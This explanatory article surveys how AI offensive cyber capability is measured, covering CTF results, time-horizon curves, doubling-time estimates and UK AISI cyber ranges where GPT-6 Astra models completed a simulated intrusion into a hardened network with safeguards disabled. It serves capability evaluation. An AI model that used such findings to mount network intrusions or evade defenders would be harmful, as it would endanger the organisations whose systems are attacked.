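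Claude didn't keep up this pace on harder challenges. In June, at Airbnb's invitation-only contest for about 180 teams from technology companies, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and rose to fourth place. Over the next two days it solved only two more and dropped to 39th. In April it had solved nothing at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests, although about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also scored zero.

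Other agents did better against strong opposition. OpenAI's GPT-5 finished 25th in elite competition, ahead of 93% of the human field and between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. The same model had solved only a third of the Cybench challenges under Alias Robotics' limits, which is another reason to doubt that capped scores show the most a model can do. Alias Robotics' own agent came sixth among more than 1,200 teams at a contest on industrial systems, and won $50,000 at the Neurogrid event with 41 of 45 flags.

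An agent's speed in these races is its own running time, not the first solve time of the challenges it solves. The scaffold that solved Randsubware took 4.9 minutes, while the fastest human team took almost six hours. Solving a challenge with a first solve time of six hours therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work productively for that long.

Ratios between human and agent times can also mislead. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that their agent was 11 times as fast as people over 54 challenges, taking 31 hours in total while people took nearly 15 days. People supposedly spent almost ten of those days, two-thirds of their total, on challenges rated "very easy", but much of that was probably time when nobody was working. Without that category, the agent was 3.8 times as fast, and people were faster on the challenges rated "hard" and "insane".

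## From first solve times to time horizons and doubling times

In March 2025 METR, a research non-profit, published a chart of AI progress in programming. The chart measured each model by its 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4's is about four minutes. Security researchers soon applied the method to hacking, using first solve times for some of the human times.

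### How a success curve becomes a time horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes a human. It timed software engineers on the tasks, typically over about four attempts per task, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks. For 29% of them, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate.

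Each model then attempts the tasks without help, usually several times, and software marks each run as a success or a failure. The model's own running time plays no part. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes people t minutes. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is 50%. A more able model has a higher α, and the log-odds fall by β each time the human time doubles. The 50% horizon is therefore 2^(α/β) minutes. METR plots the horizons against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale and draws a straight line through the best models of each period, and the slope of that line gives the doubling time.

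Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 6 minutes and a β of 0.6. A 12-minute task is one doubling longer, so the log-odds are −0.6 and the chance of success is about 35%. A 96-minute task is four doublings longer, which gives log-odds of −2.4 and a chance of about 8%. An 80% chance of success corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, which the model reaches on tasks 2.3 doublings shorter than 6 minutes. Its 80% horizon is therefore about 1.2 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

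If the same model attempts twelve independent 96-minute tasks, the chance that it solves at least one is 1 − 0.917^12, or about 65%. If it does, its longest solved task will be 16 times its 50% horizon. By late 2024, several models had solved a 75-minute Cybench challenge at least once, but the best horizon Peters found in mid-2025 was six minutes.

### Three estimates for hacking

Peters combined 552 tasks from five datasets. In 362 of them, the model has to produce or complete a terminal command, which takes a person between a second and four minutes. Another 150 are challenges from InterCode-CTF and the NYU collection, and the last 40 are from Cybench. Only Cybench came with recorded human times. Peters estimated the times for the other contest challenges with help from an AI model, using Cybench tasks as reference points, so any bias in Cybench's first solve times carried over to those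 estimates.

Each model had one attempt per task and could use its tools at most 15 or 25 times on a contest challenge. The 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every five months from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. The small model o4-mini ranked slightly above larger ones, including o3 from the same company. Peters found no problems in the logs and attributed this to noise, because he had few tasks longer than ten minutes and a handful of lucky solves could change the ranking.

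Peters and a colleague, Jack Payne, set out to fix these weaknesses. In a plan from late 2025, Peters listed repeated runs, newer models, tests based on real software vulnerabilities, and time estimates from a paid security expert. The work grew into a study with ten security professionals, *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons*. Peters reports in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that it also grew into a non-profit in Australia, Lyptus Research. Clark (2026) links to the study and its public data in *Import AI 452*.

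Lyptus used 291 tasks. The horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. With two million tokens per task, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had 50% horizons of roughly three hours. Both models were above the two trend lines, according to 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, a summary of Clark's newsletter.

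Britain's AISI uses its own suite of tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures time horizons at an 80% success rate and allows 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, and in February 2026 it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI considers it unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend.

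| Study | Source of human times | Limit per task | Reported horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | First solve times for Cybench, estimates elsewhere | 15 or 25 tool calls on contest challenges | 6 min at 50% | 5 months, 2019 to 2025 |
| Lyptus Research | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 2 million tokens | About 3 h at 50% | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
| AISI | Timed experts for over a third, expert estimates for the rest | 2.5 million tokens | 16 min at 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 4.7 months since late 2024 |

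### Why the levels differ more than the recent rates

The best models in the Lyptus study came out about eight months after the newest model Peters tested. At a five-month doubling time, 6 minutes would grow to about 18 over those eight months. Reaching three hours instead would take a doubling roughly every seven weeks, much faster than any of the three studies found. That leaves a factor of about ten to be explained by differences in measurement.

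Human times probably explain much of the difference, because winning teams are faster than ordinary professionals. Lyptus had professionals calibrate its times and planned to reconcile their estimates with first solve times where those existed. Lyptus also added two collections of tasks based on real vulnerabilities. The budget changed too. Peters had capped it at 25 tool calls per Cybench challenge, and tight caps had already held models back in the 2024 tests.

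The 16-minute figure in the table is an 80% horizon, so it isn't directly comparable to Peters's figure, even though the two numbers are close. The corresponding 50% horizon depends on the slope of the institute's own curve. With the slope from the worked example, it would be about 80 minutes.

None of this necessarily affects the doubling time. If professionals took ten times as long as winning teams on every task, all the horizons would be ten times longer but would double just as fast. The doubling time changes only if the ratio between the two times varies with task length. For example, if winning teams are further ahead on hard challenges, so that professional time rises as first solve time to the power of 1.2, a doubling time of five months would become 5 ÷ 1.2, or about 4.2 months.

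The agreement on rates is weaker than the table suggests. Peters's five-month doubling time covers the period since 2019, for which Lyptus found 9.8 months. The two studies disagree mainly about the oldest models. At Peters's rate, the horizon doubled about 13 times between GPT-2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Counting back from Gemini 2.5 Pro's six minutes gives GPT-2 a horizon of a few hundredths of a second, shorter than any task Peters used. Lyptus's chart puts GPT-2 at 30 seconds. Peters had entered zeros for GPT-2 and GPT-3 on all contest challenges without running them, which he considered fair. His horizons for those two models therefore rested on terminal commands that take seconds, and most of those times were estimates.

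The recent estimates are better evidence. Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months and the British institute's of 4.7 months come from different tasks and experts, and the institute calculates from METR's results that horizons for programming doubled every 4.2 months over about the same period. Even the differences between these estimates compound. Over two years, a doubling time of 5.7 months multiplies the horizon by about 19, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by about 34. The institute's earlier estimate of eight months would multiply it by only eight.

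### Few long tasks and tight token limits

Only six tasks in AISI's suite take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few timed human attempts at them. A different six could have given noticeably longer or shorter horizons. The trend is also based on a small number of models. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model has much effect on the trend. This check doesn't show how much the trend depends on the choice of long tasks, because every model faced the same six.

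Token limits have a larger effect. When Lyptus raised the budget for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million tokens, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. This increase is almost 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the study's recent rate. According to The Decoder, the researchers took this as a sign that they were still underestimating the rate of progress.

Some of the gain may have come from second attempts, since AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes the 10.5-hour figure as the result of rerunning the tasks that the model had failed. On the worked curve, a second independent attempt at every failed task would lengthen the 50% horizon by a factor of 2.8 without a larger token budget, compared with the observed increase of 3.4. However, real attempts are far from independent. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's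 runs at a given task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. A second attempt therefore adds much less than the simple formula implies, and the larger budget probably accounts for most of the gain.

The British institute accepts that its token cap understates what models can do. It keeps the cap so that results stay comparable over the years, and because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. But newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed cap holds back the latest models most and makes the trend look slower.

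### A statistical critique of the curve

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's programming tasks and 26 models. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve and checked the predictions on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The flexible versions scored better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy.

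The new curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes because tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The correction matters most for models from around the time of GPT-4, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The old and new curves are almost the same for the strongest models.

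Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated a general ability score for each model, and the rescaled scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore track rising ability accurately even where its conversion into minutes is off. Peters's six-minute horizon for hacking lies inside the flat stretch, which is a reason for caution about that figure. But the analysis covered only programming, and hacking tasks could have a flat stretch somewhere else or none.

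Human time may also predict AI success poorly in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to apply the method to video understanding, where human time and AI success were only weakly correlated. They also see no reason why the relationship should stay the same for tasks longer than those tested so far, which is a problem for extending a trend line to tasks that take people a week or a month. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical programming puzzles, likewise treats horizons as summaries of one particular test that depend on the tasks, the choice of human baseline and the mix of attempts.

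### When models stop failing

A logistic curve can estimate a model's time horizon precisely only if the model fails some of the tasks. If it solves even the longest tasks every time, researchers can tell that its horizon is long, but not how long. This has happened with the British suite. Under the 2.5-million-token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once the institute removed the cap. As a result, the upper ends of both models' error bars are very high.

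Harder tests still separate the models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short, well-defined challenges at least once, so that set leaves little room to measure further progress. On FrontierCyber, which requires finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, it succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are a weak guide to difficulty for AI.

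Unlike single challenges, cyber ranges test whether an agent can plan a long attack and recover when a step fails. The British institute's first two ranges simulated small networks without defenders, and the agent started with initial access. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

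The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders had left a weak route for the agent to find in earlier ranges, but they planted none in this one and followed many of the defensive practices recommended to companies.

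AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, with a twelfth lost to an infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to the fastest run, which cost about $50.

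Both models had a perfect score, so only time and cost distinguish them. Twelve successes in twelve runs also leave some doubt about reliability, because they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% at 95% confidence. The result also can't extend a time-horizon chart. The five months that some coverage compared with the five-hour run were the time the institute spent building the network, not breaking into it.

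The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make them refuse or limit help with hacking. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with those safeguards on and vets people who want broader access. The test therefore provides evidence of what the model can do, but little evidence of what an ordinary user could get it to do.

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching the network and responding. A real team might have noticed an intruder during a 15-hour attack, and the test did not show whether the models could have avoided detection. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. An attacker therefore had fewer ways in but also less to search. The models had no internet access, which, if anything, made their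 task harder.

A configuration mistake helped the models by giving them more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They received no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The successful runs are therefore much better evidence that the models can move through a hardened network than that they can break into one from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.
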